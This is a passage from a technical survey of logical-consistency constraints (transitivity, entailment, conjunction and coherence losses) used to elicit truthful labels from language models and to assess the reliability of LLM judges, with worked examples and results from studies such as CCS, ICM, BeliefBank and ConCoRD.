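The triplet loss adds a third item, C, as an anchor. It is zero if C's score is closer to one of the other two scores than to the other by at least the margin:

max(0, m − | |s_C − s_A| − |s_C − s_B| |)

If A, C and B have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, C is 0.2 from A and 0.6 from B, and the loss is zero. If C scores 0.5 instead, both distances are 0.4 and the loss is 0.2. Uneven spacing therefore gives a lower loss. Stoehr and colleagues add another term to stop the anchor and its nearer neighbour from collapsing to the same score.

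The listwise loss is computed over all the items at once. With four items, the probe gives each item four numbers, which indicate whether it reaches the first, second, third and fourth levels. An item at the third level should get 1, 1, 1, 0. If each item is at a different level, the first numbers add up to 4 across the items, the second to 3, the third to 2 and the fourth to 1. The loss encourages these totals and pushes each number towards 0 or 1.

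Stoehr and colleagues designed the listwise loss to guarantee transitivity, and they write that pairwise and pointwise methods do not guarantee it. This is true of the pairwise questions but not of the margin and triplet probes. As the paper acknowledges, those probes output a single score for each item, and if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. The listwise probe also uses one direction in activation space for all its levels. As with CCS and negation, the loss only affects which direction training finds, and the output satisfies the constraint for any direction.

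Stoehr and colleagues tested two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, on fact-based tasks, such as ordering adjectives by intensity and countries by size, and context-based tasks, such as ordering the people and organisations in a news passage by importance. The triplet loss, rather than the stricter one, gave the best rankings for both models and both kinds of task. The probes generally beat prompting the same model, and they performed about as well as prompting MPT-7B, which is more than fifty times larger. All methods did worse on the context-based tasks, and DeBERTa's accuracy fell the most. Probes trained on some rankings and tested on others worked best on adjectives and product reviews, where the tasks are similar.

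These scores should be compared with a high baseline. Like CCS, the method can't tell the top of a ranking from the bottom, so the researchers count whichever direction is more accurate. If they choose the direction separately for each ranking, a random order of four items gets 69% of its comparisons right on average. The adjective rankings average between four and five items.

### One wrong comparison

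Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C, D. A judge makes all six comparisons and gets only one wrong, "D beats A".

This creates two circular triads, which are sets of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. In one, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. In the other, A beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Reversing "D beats A" breaks both cycles, while reversing any other comparison breaks at most one. Reversing "D beats A" is therefore the only smallest repair, and it restores the correct ranking.

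Circular triads can be counted from the number of wins alone. If item i wins sᵢ comparisons out of n − 1, then

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triads. The second term counts the triads in which one item beats the other two, which are exactly the triads without a circle. Here the items have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so the formula gives 4 − 2 = 2.

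Pokharel and colleagues recommend a classical measure of a judge's reliability, the coefficient of consistency. It equals 1 minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest number possible. This judge has two circular triads, the most that four items allow, so the coefficient is 0. That is the worst possible score, even though the judge made only one mistake, which is easy to repair.

Most mistakes are harder to repair. Any one of the six comparisons could have been the wrong one:

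| The one error | Circular triads | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A, C beats B, or D beats C | 0 | None, so the error stays |
| C beats A, or D beats B | 1 | Three equally small ones, only one of them right |
| D beats A | 2 | One, and it is right |

If a single comparison is wrong and its two items are neighbours in the true ranking, the result is another valid ranking, so transitivity can't detect the error. If the items are two places apart, the result violates transitivity, but the violation doesn't show which comparison is wrong. If they are at least three places apart, the repair that changes the fewest comparisons is always the right one.

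Judges tend to make mistakes about items that are close together. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests an automatic judge called JEV on 27,367 comparisons, each presented in both orders. JEV could also declare a tie, so its choice could have a probability below 0.5. When it did, the winner changed with the order in 37% of pairs. When the probability was above 0.95, the winner changed in none of 12,103 pairs. Each change is a failure of asymmetry, since A beats B in one order and B beats A in the other.

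This may explain why repair has had disappointing results. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four language models compare summaries by eight systems, then computed the ranking that reversed the fewest of each model's judgements. Compared with a ranking by number of wins, the repaired ranking matched the human coherence ranking on one more of the 28 pairs of systems for one judge, one fewer for another, and the same number for the other two.

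### How closure spreads the error

A method can also use transitivity to make fewer comparisons. It accepts the results of some comparisons and infers whatever follows from them, which is called taking the transitive closure.

Suppose the method first accepts "D beats A", "A beats B" and "B beats C". Closure then gives the ranking D, A, B, C. D should be last, so three of the six comparisons are wrong, although the judge made only one mistake. The judge would have correctly ranked B and C above D, but the method either skips those comparisons or rejects the answers as inconsistent.

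If the method had instead started with "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats D", it would have inferred the correct ranking and rejected "D beats A". With the six comparisons in random order, it accepts this error about 52% of the time. Any ranking that places D above A gets at least three comparisons wrong, because B can't be both below A and above D, and neither can C. The method therefore turns one error into more than 1.5 errors on average.

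Collecting all the comparisons before repairing any of them avoids this dependence on order, but it takes more computation. Finding the smallest repair also becomes very hard with many items, although an exact search is feasible for eight. Accepting the judge's most confident comparisons first is a compromise that needs less computation, and it helps as long as the judge's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

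### When the correct labels form a cycle

So far there has been a correct ranking to recover. Transitivity is a misdescribed constraint if there isn't one.

Majority voting is the classic example of how transitive individual rankings can produce intransitive group preferences. Suppose three annotators rank three replies, from best to worst, as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it.

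If the task is to predict which reply most annotators prefer, the correct labels form this cycle, so every ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong. The rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each get one wrong, and their reverses get two wrong. Each wrong comparison mislabels both a claim and its reverse, so even the best ranking has two wrong labels out of six.

Mixed criteria can have the same effect within a single judge. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes how to build such cycles from replies rated for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. In each cycle, reply A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third. Each comparison is correct on its own quality, but no single ranking of the replies fits all three.

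*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cycles among language models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. It compares two models at a time by a vote across three measures, chosen from six that include accuracy, running time and output length. Cycles were widespread, but the criterion was loose, because an exam subject counted as cyclic if any of the 20 possible sets of three measures produced a cycle.

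Stating a single criterion removes this kind of cycle. Scoring items by a fixed weighted sum of several qualities also works, because every item then has one score. "More helpful and harmless" gives neither a single criterion nor fixed weights, so a dataset with three or more replies to each query could contain real cycles under that description.

A model's judgements can form a cycle even when the correct labels don't. Cities have definite populations, so "has more people than" is transitive even if a model's judgements about it aren't. For preferences, there may be no fact beyond the judgements themselves.

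### Cycles in the judgements of language models and people

If a judge picks winners at random, a quarter of all triads are circular, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three comparisons form a circle. The language models in recent studies usually produce much lower rates of circular triads, but the rates vary widely.

| Study | Judge | What it compared | Share with a cycle or other violation |
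|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Replies by three models to the same instruction | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | The same | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Long answers to the same question | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout | The same | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The same | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | Eight summaries of each of 30 articles | 0.8–4.1% |
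| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 80 responses, every pair | 0.8% |

All of these language models are well behind the best current ones, and stronger judges will probably have lower rates.

Xu and colleagues ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were least transitive when the three models being compared were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were close to random throughout, and on more than 96% of instructions at least one of its three verdicts changed when the replies swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where order made no difference, so position wasn't the only cause of intransitivity.

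A judge that produces few cycles on average can still produce many on particular articles. Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle in 33% to 67% of articles, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. For one article, Mistral Small's verdicts on coherence made 17 of the 56 triads circular, where the maximum possible with eight items is 20.

Much higher figures usually come from a different measure. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to a cycle of any length. It also counts a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie, and a chain of ties can complete a cycle. In the earlier example with "D beats A", this measure would be 100%, because all four items belong to a cycle.

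Random noise is the simplest explanation for cycles. A judge might have one underlying ranking and sometimes make mistakes, especially about close items. Chawla and colleagues tested this with seven models on four tasks, comparing every pair among 50 items with several wordings and in both orders. Under a broad class of noise models, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The seven models' judgements broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every case, even with the wording and order fixed.

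GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should sacrifice. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers often mix several rankings, each transitive by itself, much like the votes of the three annotators. A mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. But a mixture can also fit answers that reflect confusion rather than competing values. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's answers about the populations of American cities took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, even though there is only one correct order.

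People's preferences can form cycles too. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some chose the larger prize when two gambles had similar chances, but the better chance when the chances were far apart. A chain of gambles, each preferred to the one before, therefore ended with one they liked less than the first. Because Tversky selected participants who were prone to this pattern, his experiment shows that systematic cycles exist in people but doesn't measure how common they are. It can therefore be compared with language models on how cycles arise, but not on how often they occur.

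Cycles are a rather weak guide to a judge's accuracy. In Jahan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had over three times as many violations as GPT-4o, but it agreed with human choices 68% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning made pairwise judgements more accurate but less transitive. When Yu and colleagues removed the comparisons that caused cycles from a judge's training data, their measure of intransitivity fell from 64% to 51%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

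*Who can we trust?* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side, finding that judges with fewer cycles had higher estimated reliability, with a correlation of 0.90. But the reliability estimates come from a statistical model that combines the judges' verdicts, so they are not the same as accuracy against human labels.

Fitting a ranking to many comparisons has had clearer benefits than removing cycles. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts its chance of winning from the difference in strengths. Compared with the usual method of testing every model against one fixed opponent, this raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4% by one measure and from 82.1% to 86.3% by another. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements contained cycles on single instructions, but not when its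 win rates were averaged across all the instructions.

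## Entailment: one-way constraints and how they combine

A single statement can entail another, whereas transitivity needs two comparisons to reach a conclusion. If an animal is a husky, it is a dog, and if a proof is correct, its third step is valid. People can list such entailments for almost any subject, so they are an obvious source of extra constraints. Their weakness is that they work in only one direction. The conclusion must be True if the premise is True, but it can be either True or False if the premise is False.

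### What a one-way rule excludes

Labelling every statement true, or every statement false, satisfies any set of entailments between plain statements. These entailments therefore can't prevent the labels from collapsing to a single value, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses logical constraints mainly to prevent this.

Entailments become more informative in chains. "Husky" entails "dog", "dog" entails "mammal" and "mammal" entails "animal". Once one statement in the chain is True, all the later ones are too, so labellings differ only in where the True labels begin, if there are any. This leaves 5 of the 16 possible labellings, the same number that "at most one" leaves for four rival answers. Two of the five are the constant labellings, all True and all False.

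Entailments can also reveal which label means True, which negation pairs can't. Suppose every label is the wrong way round:

| Correct labels of a and b | Flipped labels | Does the flip break "a entails b"? |
|---|---|---|
| True, True | False, False | No |
| False, False | True, True | No |
| False, True | True, False | Yes |

An entailment rule exposes flipped labels only when its premise is false and its conclusion is true. For a poodle, "husky" is False and the other three statements in the chain are True. Flipping these labels makes the poodle a husky but not a dog, which breaks the first rule. A dataset of textbook inferences would never expose a flip, because every premise and conclusion in it is true.

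### The conjunction test

Conjunctions provide entailments on any subject, because "A and B" entails both A and B. In an appendix to the paper that introduced CCS, Burns and colleagues describe how to use this to find which of CCS's two clusters of statements is the true one. If A and B land in different clusters, exactly one of them is true, so "A and B" must be false, and the cluster that contains it is the false one. "A or B" must be true, so it should land in the other cluster.

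The four possible cases show how often the test applies:

| A | B | "A and B" | Flipped labels, in the same order | Entailment that the flip breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | False, False, False | None |
| True | False | False | False, True, True | "A and B" entails A |
| False | True | False | True, False, True | "A and B" entails B |
| False | False | False | True, True, True | None |

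If A and B are independent and each is true half the time, the four rows are equally likely, so a quarter of the conjunctions are true. Flipped labels break a rule in the two rows where A and B differ, which are half the cases and the ones the appendix uses. The test doesn't require an even split of true and false statements, but it needs more pairs without one. If 90% of the statements are true, A and B differ in only 18% of pairs.

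Random errors have a limited effect. If a probe sorts 80% of statements and conjunctions correctly, with independent errors, a pair split between clusters gives the right sign about 70% of the time. A majority vote over several such pairs is therefore usually right.

Systematic errors are more serious, because the test assumes that the probe handles "and" correctly. If a probe always puts "A and B" in the same cluster as B, its votes will be random. If it puts "A and B" in the true cluster whenever either part is true, it in effect treats "and" as "or", and every vote will be for the wrong sign. The disjunction helps detect both failures. When A and B are in different clusters, "A and B" and "A or B" should also be in different clusters, but these faulty probes would put them together.

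In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that truth probes trained on simple statements generalised well to logical transformations of those statements. This is somewhat encouraging, but not every model had a consistent truth direction. More capable models represented truth more strongly, especially under negation, so the test is probably more reliable for those models.

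Normalisation can also spoil the test. If the clusters are right, every conjunction in the test is false, so normalising these conjunctions as a separate group would remove the information about truth, as it does when every answer is "Yes". The averages should therefore come from a mixed set of statements.

Conjunctions help less with a method that searches over labels, such as ICM, than with a probe. Reversing a probe's single direction flips a conjunction along with its parts. A label search can instead flip A and B, then label "A and B" to match. For example, if A is true and B is false, labelling A False, B True and "A and B" False is consistent. Any labelling of the basic statements can be extended to their conjunctions this way, so logic alone never excludes the flipped labelling.

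The conjunctions do make the flipped labelling harder to predict. A model that has learned from the other labels that "True" means false would predict the label True for every false conjunction. But in half of the pairs, one part is true and the other false, so logical consistency requires the conjunction to be labelled False. The correct labelling has no such mismatch, so mutual predictability should favour it more strongly once the dataset includes the conjunctions.

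### Measuring many links at once

A set of statements may involve negation, entailment and conjunction at once. Writing a separate loss for each relation is awkward and can miss conflicts that appear only when the relations are considered together. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) proposes one loss that covers all of these relations.

They start with a list of credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The list q is coherent if some probability distribution over the possible states of the world gives every statement its listed probability. If q is not coherent, its incoherence is the distance to the nearest list p that is:

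L*(q) = the minimum, over all coherent p, of Σᵢ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ)

The function ℓ measures how far apart two credences are. With ℓ(p, q) = 2(p − q)², the loss for a statement and its negation is exactly the consistency loss of CCS. For example, if the credences are 0.9 and 0.3, the nearest coherent pair is 0.8 and 0.2. Each credence moves by 0.1, which adds 0.02 to the loss, and the total of 0.04 equals (0.9 + 0.3 − 1)².

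The same method gives a loss for entailment. If a entails b, the credences are coherent when q_a ≤ q_b, and the loss is zero. Otherwise, the nearest coherent pair sets both credences to their average, and the loss is (q_a − q_b)².

Hess and Levine use the weather to show what happens with more statements. Credences in "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" are coherent if they obey four inequalities:

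- P(warm and rainy) ≥ 0
- P(warm) ≥ P(warm and rainy)
- P(rainy) ≥ P(warm and rainy)
- 1 + P(warm and rainy) ≥ P(warm) + P(rainy)

The second and third constraints are entailments. The fourth involves all three statements, so no check on pairs can replace it. For example, credences of 0.8 for warmth, 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for both satisfy the two entailments. But the probability of both must then be at least 0.5, so 0.3 is too low. The nearest coherent credences are about 0.73, 0.63 and 0.37, and the loss is about 0.027.

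Combining relations in this way doesn't remove every trivial solution. Credences of 0.5 in all three weather statements are coherent, because it could be warm exactly when it rains. So are credences of 0 in all three or 1 in all three. Adding "not warm" to the list rules out giving every statement 0 or every statement 1, but not giving every statement 0.5. Something must therefore still push the probe's credences away from 0.5, and in CCS the confidence loss does this.

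Hess and Levine discuss several replacements for that loss, and argue that the right distance ℓ might make it unnecessary. Suppose ℓ is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability differs from another, and random noise with variance S² is added before the probe's sigmoid. For a statement with credence p and its negation, the expected incoherence is about S²p(1 − p)/2. This is highest at p = 0.5 and close to zero for confident answers, so minimising it would favour confidence. These are proposals for training probes, and whether they would find truth more often than CCS is an open question.

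Andrews and Sarkar (2026) have already used this distance for measurement. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they asked 15 models for the probabilities that a share's return would fall in various ranges. They measure distance by the largest change in any one credence. This distance equals the profit per unit staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the two together 0.8167. Spreading the gap of 0.0334 evenly over the three credences changes each by about 0.011, which is the guaranteed profit per unit staked.

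The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's average rose by 0.0024 when the questions covered links between two shares as well as each share separately. Adding questions can never lower this measure, but a comparison that kept the number of questions fixed also found more incoherence when the logical links were richer.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is encouraging for methods that search for coherence, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, however inaccurate the forecast turns out to be.

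For True and False labels, a solver can do the equivalent check. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes running a solver after each new answer to see whether all the answers so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver returns an "unsat core", a subset of the answers that can't all be true together. This finds conflicts that pairwise checks like ICM's can miss. Suppose the listed rules are "husky entails dog" and "dog entails mammal", and "dog" has no label yet. Labelling "husky" True and "mammal" False breaks neither rule directly, but no label for "dog" can satisfy both.

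The search could restore consistency by making either "husky" False or "mammal" True, so finding the conflict doesn't determine how to repair it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about beliefs in general, that coherence may require a set of beliefs to change without specifying how. In practice, the choice usually has to depend on the model's confidence in each statement.

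### How often models respect the five relations

The September 2026 paper by Richardson and colleagues measured how well twelve pretrained models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, respect five relations: transitivity, implication (another name for entailment), negation, and exclusivity between categories and between places. "Transitivity" here means chains of categories, such as golden retriever, dog and mammal, rather than comparisons. The scoring has three steps:

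1. Each statement is a sentence with its last word missing, such as "A golden retriever is a ___", and the model gives a probability to a particular word, such as "dog".
2. Even a correct word has a low probability if many others could follow. The researchers therefore raise its log odds by the entropy of the likeliest next words, which reflects how many plausible alternatives there are.
3. They treat the adjusted probabilities as independent and compute the probability that the labels satisfy the constraint. The model passes if this is higher than for coin flips, which means above 87.5% for transitivity, 75% for implication and 50% for the others.

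The table gives the percentage of tests that the smallest and largest models in each family passed. For comparison, the last row gives the calculated pass rate for adjusted probabilities drawn uniformly at random.

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Categories | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 |
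| Llama 3.2, 1B | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |
| Random probabilities | 66 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Surprisingly, larger models did worse on transitivity and implication. Richardson and colleagues explain that larger models tend to give a higher probability to the specific premise and a lower one to the broad conclusion. In the Gemma family, the conclusion's average probability was 0.17 above the premise's in the smallest model and 0.24 below it in the largest.

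One of their examples is *Ctenocephalides felis*, the cat flea. The smallest Gemma model gave "flea" a probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, so the probability of breaking the rule that fleas are insects was 0.07 × 0.22, or about 0.02. The largest gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03, so its probability of breaking the rule was about 0.81. But the larger model has identified the species, and "flea" is the natural next word, so this result surely doesn't mean that it treats fleas as something other than insects. The smaller model passes because it gives the premise a low probability, and the rule constrains nothing when its premise is False.

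A further test in the same paper supports this reading. The premises and conclusions in the implication set are all true, so Richardson and colleagues also required the models to accept both. The smallest and largest Gemma models passed this stricter test 39.5% and 40.7% of the time, and the Qwen models 51.6% and 53.3%. The decline with size disappeared in these two families but remained in Llama, where the pass rate fell from 60.8% to 43.9%. Anyone who uses entailments to check a labelling should similarly count how many satisfied rules have a True premise.

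Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their method handles only single-word completions, treats the statements as independent and uses artificial examples that may contain errors. The models are also far behind the best current ones.

The low negation scores also need to be read with caution. A model passes the negation test only if its probabilities for a statement and its negation are on opposite sides of 0.5, so these models put both on the same side about four times in five. Other ways of asking give very different rates. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) defined three labels, stated that exactly one applied, and asked whether each label was right and whether it was not right. Judged by the first word of its answer, Qwen3.8-27B put both probabilities on the same side in 42% of cases, compared with 12% when it wrote them out as numbers.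 Jev, a commercial model that answers with probabilities instead of text, did so in 7% of cases.

Stating the full list of labels also avoids a problem with Richardson and colleagues' "exactly one" version of exclusivity. Their category test pairs neighbours in a taxonomy, such as mammal and reptile, which don't cover all animals, so the constraint would penalise a model for correctly rejecting both labels for a sparrow.

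This may also explain some of the failures on places. Two other adjustments, which generally raise the probabilities more, increased the largest Gemma model's score from 23.8% to 44.4% and 59.4%. This suggests that many failing pairs had two low probabilities, which break "exactly one" but not "at most one". Every model's negation score stayed below 24% under each of the three adjustments.

### Where entailments come from

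People can write entailments by hand, take them from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), or have a model supply them. Two systems from 2021 and 2022 show what each source contributes. Both used question-answering models that are tiny by current standards.

For *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) collected 2,612 rules about animals and plants, mostly from the knowledge graph ConceptNet, and filtered the implications by hand. Most of the rules were implications such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The rest expressed exclusivity, the "at most one" constraint, as implications with a negative conclusion, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". Each rule and each of the model's answers had a weight, and a solver chose the labels with the lowest total weight of broken rules and overruled answers.

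This raised the share of applicable rules that the labels satisfied from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy, measured by F1, also rose from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 falls when a system labels false statements True or misses true ones. Most of the model's errors were false statements labelled True, such as "a pine is a vertebrate". The model had also labelled "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a tree" True, so changing the "vertebrate" label to False broke the fewest rules.

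There are two reasons to discount the gain. First, annotators labelled only the statements that no other statement implied, and the rules supplied the remaining labels, so the test partly measures agreement with the rules that the solver enforced. Second, putting three of the system's earlier answers about the same animal or plant into the prompt achieved about half the gain from the rules without a solver, raising F1 to 77.8.

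Kassner and colleagues added backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or ...", to discourage labelling everything False. Labelling everything False still satisfies these rules, since "X has a tail" is then False as well, but the weight on the model's own True answers counts against it. If the model is confident that X has a tail, the backward rule penalises denying that X is any of the animals with tails.

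The backward rules can also introduce errors. The model had correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but the solver changed the answer to True because rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak hints of this kind added up.

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced the handwritten rules with a language-inference model, which predicts whether one statement entails or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, discards predictions below a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a solver. On the BeliefBank facts, it raised F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 for the smaller of two models. The handwritten rules reached only 0.862, even though they had helped to produce the test labels. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than rigidly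 following a fixed list.

Removing one relation at a time gave mixed results:

| F1 on the BeliefBank facts | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.831 | 0.855 |
| Entailments only | 0.827 | 0.917 |
| Contradictions only | 0.892 | 0.865 |
| Both | 0.914 | 0.931 |

Entailments were useless by themselves for the smaller model but gave the larger one most of its gain. The combination was best for both.

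ConCoRD also had to deal with a side effect of one-way rules. Suppose a premise has ten consequences, nine labelled True and one mistakenly labelled False. The False label counts against the premise, and the nine True labels don't offset it, because their rules are satisfied whether the premise is True or False. If the inference model is 90% confident in each rule, the single mistake multiplies the odds against the premise by ten.

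The "entailment correction" gives full credit only when premise and conclusion are both True, and partial credit when the premise is False. When the rules have equal confidence, the premise stays True if more than half of its consequences are True. The correction raised the larger model's F1 from 0.886 to 0.931 and helped in five of six comparisons. It also changes what the constraint means, since true consequences now support the premise. They are often reasonable evidence for it, but they don't logically imply it, and relying on them is how the rat came to be labelled a cat.

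About 28% of ConCoRD's changes to the larger model's answers were for the worse (277, against 723 for the better). ConCoRD also isn't fully unsupervised, because the researchers used labelled examples to set its confidence threshold and the weight given to the rules relative to the model's answers. BeliefBank's weights also came from labelled examples.

The labelling model can also supply the rules. Kassner and colleagues suggested asking it questions such as "Do dogs have tails?", which would save work but add noise. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a more elaborate method called Maieutic Prompting. The model writes explanations for both "true" and "false", then explanations of those explanations, and a solver finds the answer that fits them best. However, the rules and the labels can share a mistake. A model that misclassifies whales as fish might supply the rule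 "if it is a whale, it is a fish" and then label whales as having gills. The result would be consistent but wrong, and an independent source of rules might have exposed the error.

### When the entailment doesn't hold

An entailment is misdescribed if a true premise can have a false conclusion. This happens in three common ways.

**The rule has exceptions.** "If it is a bird, it can fly" is false for penguins. The correct labels for a penguin are True for "bird" and False for "can fly", so enforcing the rule makes at least one of them wrong. If the search labels "bird" False, other constraints can add more errors. For example, a rule that every animal is exactly one of mammal, bird, reptile, amphibian, fish or invertebrate would then wrongly make one of the other five True.

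An implication can fail when a word has more than one meaning. "If it is a bat, it is a mammal" holds for the animal but not for a baseball bat. Richardson and colleagues used a language model to remove such examples, along with false, obscure and ungrammatical ones, which left 1,049 of the 2,000 generated implications. In a sample of those that the filter accepted, one annotator approved 91% and another 95%, so some errors probably remained.

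**The conclusion is only probable.** Language-inference models learn from examples labelled by people, who disagree about what follows from what. Li and colleagues used 100 examples from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human judgements per example on whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The judgements for a typical example had an entropy of 1.11 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split between two answers. ChaosNLI concentrates on examples where earlier annotators had disagreed, so such disagreement is less common in general than this figure suggests. But a rule based on an example like this would be strict for some readers and wrong for others.

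Probable rules become less reliable when chained. If ten rules each hold 95% of the time, independently, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. Even a two-step chain can fail completely, as when a penguin is always a bird and a bird can usually fly, but a penguin never can.

Entailments that follow from the form of the statements avoid most of these problems. "A and B" entails A whatever A and B are about, and "the city has over a million people" entails "the city has over half a million people". Such rules are also easy to generate in large numbers. Numerical thresholds help find the sign if they fall on both sides of the true value. For a city of 700,000, the first population statement is false and the second is true, so flipping both labels breaks the rule.

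## Penalties, repairs and hard rules: what a wrong constraint does

Some constraints will be wrong. A program may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as mutually exclusive answers, or a rule may say that all birds fly, which is false for penguins. The harm depends on what the method does when the model's labels break a constraint. It can subtract a penalty and leave the labels unchanged, or change the labels until they satisfy the constraint.

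### How little ICM charges for a conflict

On paper, ICM's constraints are soft. Its score is α · P − I, where P is mutual predictability and I adds up the conflicts over all i and j:

I(y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* subtracts I, the sum of c over pairs of labels, from its score, so c has to be 1 when two labels conflict and 0 otherwise. The paper describes c as an indicator of whether two labels are consistent, which suggests the reverse. The sum also includes each pair in both orders, so it counts every conflict twice.

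One conflict therefore lowers the score by 2. The coefficient α starts at 50, and the researchers sometimes reduced it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many new labels. At α = 50, breaking a constraint raises the score if it increases the total log-probability by more than 2/50 = 0.04 (in natural logarithms). Raising the probability of a single label from 0.80 to 0.84 is enough. At α = 20 the threshold is 0.1, which is still small.

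In the earlier example of 50 pairs, the correct labelling beat the constant one with α set to 1, but the constant one wins with α set to 50. The constant labelling has a mutual predictability of about −1.0 in natural logarithms and 50 conflicts, so it scores 50 × (−1.0) − 100 = −150. The correct labelling has no conflicts but a mutual predictability of −22.3, so it scores about −1,116, and the penalty is far too small to prevent collapse.

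The search also tolerates conflicts because it accepts some changes that lower the score. It accepts a drop of size Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and falls slowly. ICM accepts a drop of 2 about 82% of the time at first, and still about 21% of the time after 1,000 steps.

This helps explain why Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left "substantial label inconsistencies" and added a separate repair step. The calculation uses their formula, in which P is a sum. If the code instead averaged the log-probabilities over n labels, each conflict would count n times as much and the correct labelling would score highest, but it would be harder to explain why repairs were needed.

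### What the repair step does

After proposing a label, ICM checks for conflicts. It picks a conflicting pair at random, lists the label combinations the constraint allows for that pair, and selects the one with the highest score. It can repeat this up to a fixed number of times. It compares the new score with the old one only after these repairs, then decides whether to accept the change.

Repairing before scoring helps the search recover from early mistakes. Suppose several labels are wrong but consistent with each other, and a new, correct label contradicts them. If ICM scored the new label first, it would probably reject it. If it repairs the contradiction first, it may correct the old labels instead.

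The repair step makes the constraint almost hard. If two claims must have different labels, the only options are True–False and False–True, and the model's confidence affects only the choice between them. If both claims are true, neither option is correct. Some conflicts may remain because the number of repairs is limited, but the tiny penalty no longer keeps a bad constraint from overriding the model's labels.

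A variant of ICM for larger datasets is stricter because it forces labels to be consistent instead of penalising inconsistency. It divides the examples into groups connected by constraints, finds the label in each group that the model is most confident about, and changes the others to be consistent with it. (In this algorithm c is 1 for consistent labels, the opposite of its meaning in the score.) The researchers used the variant to label 5,000 comparisons for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

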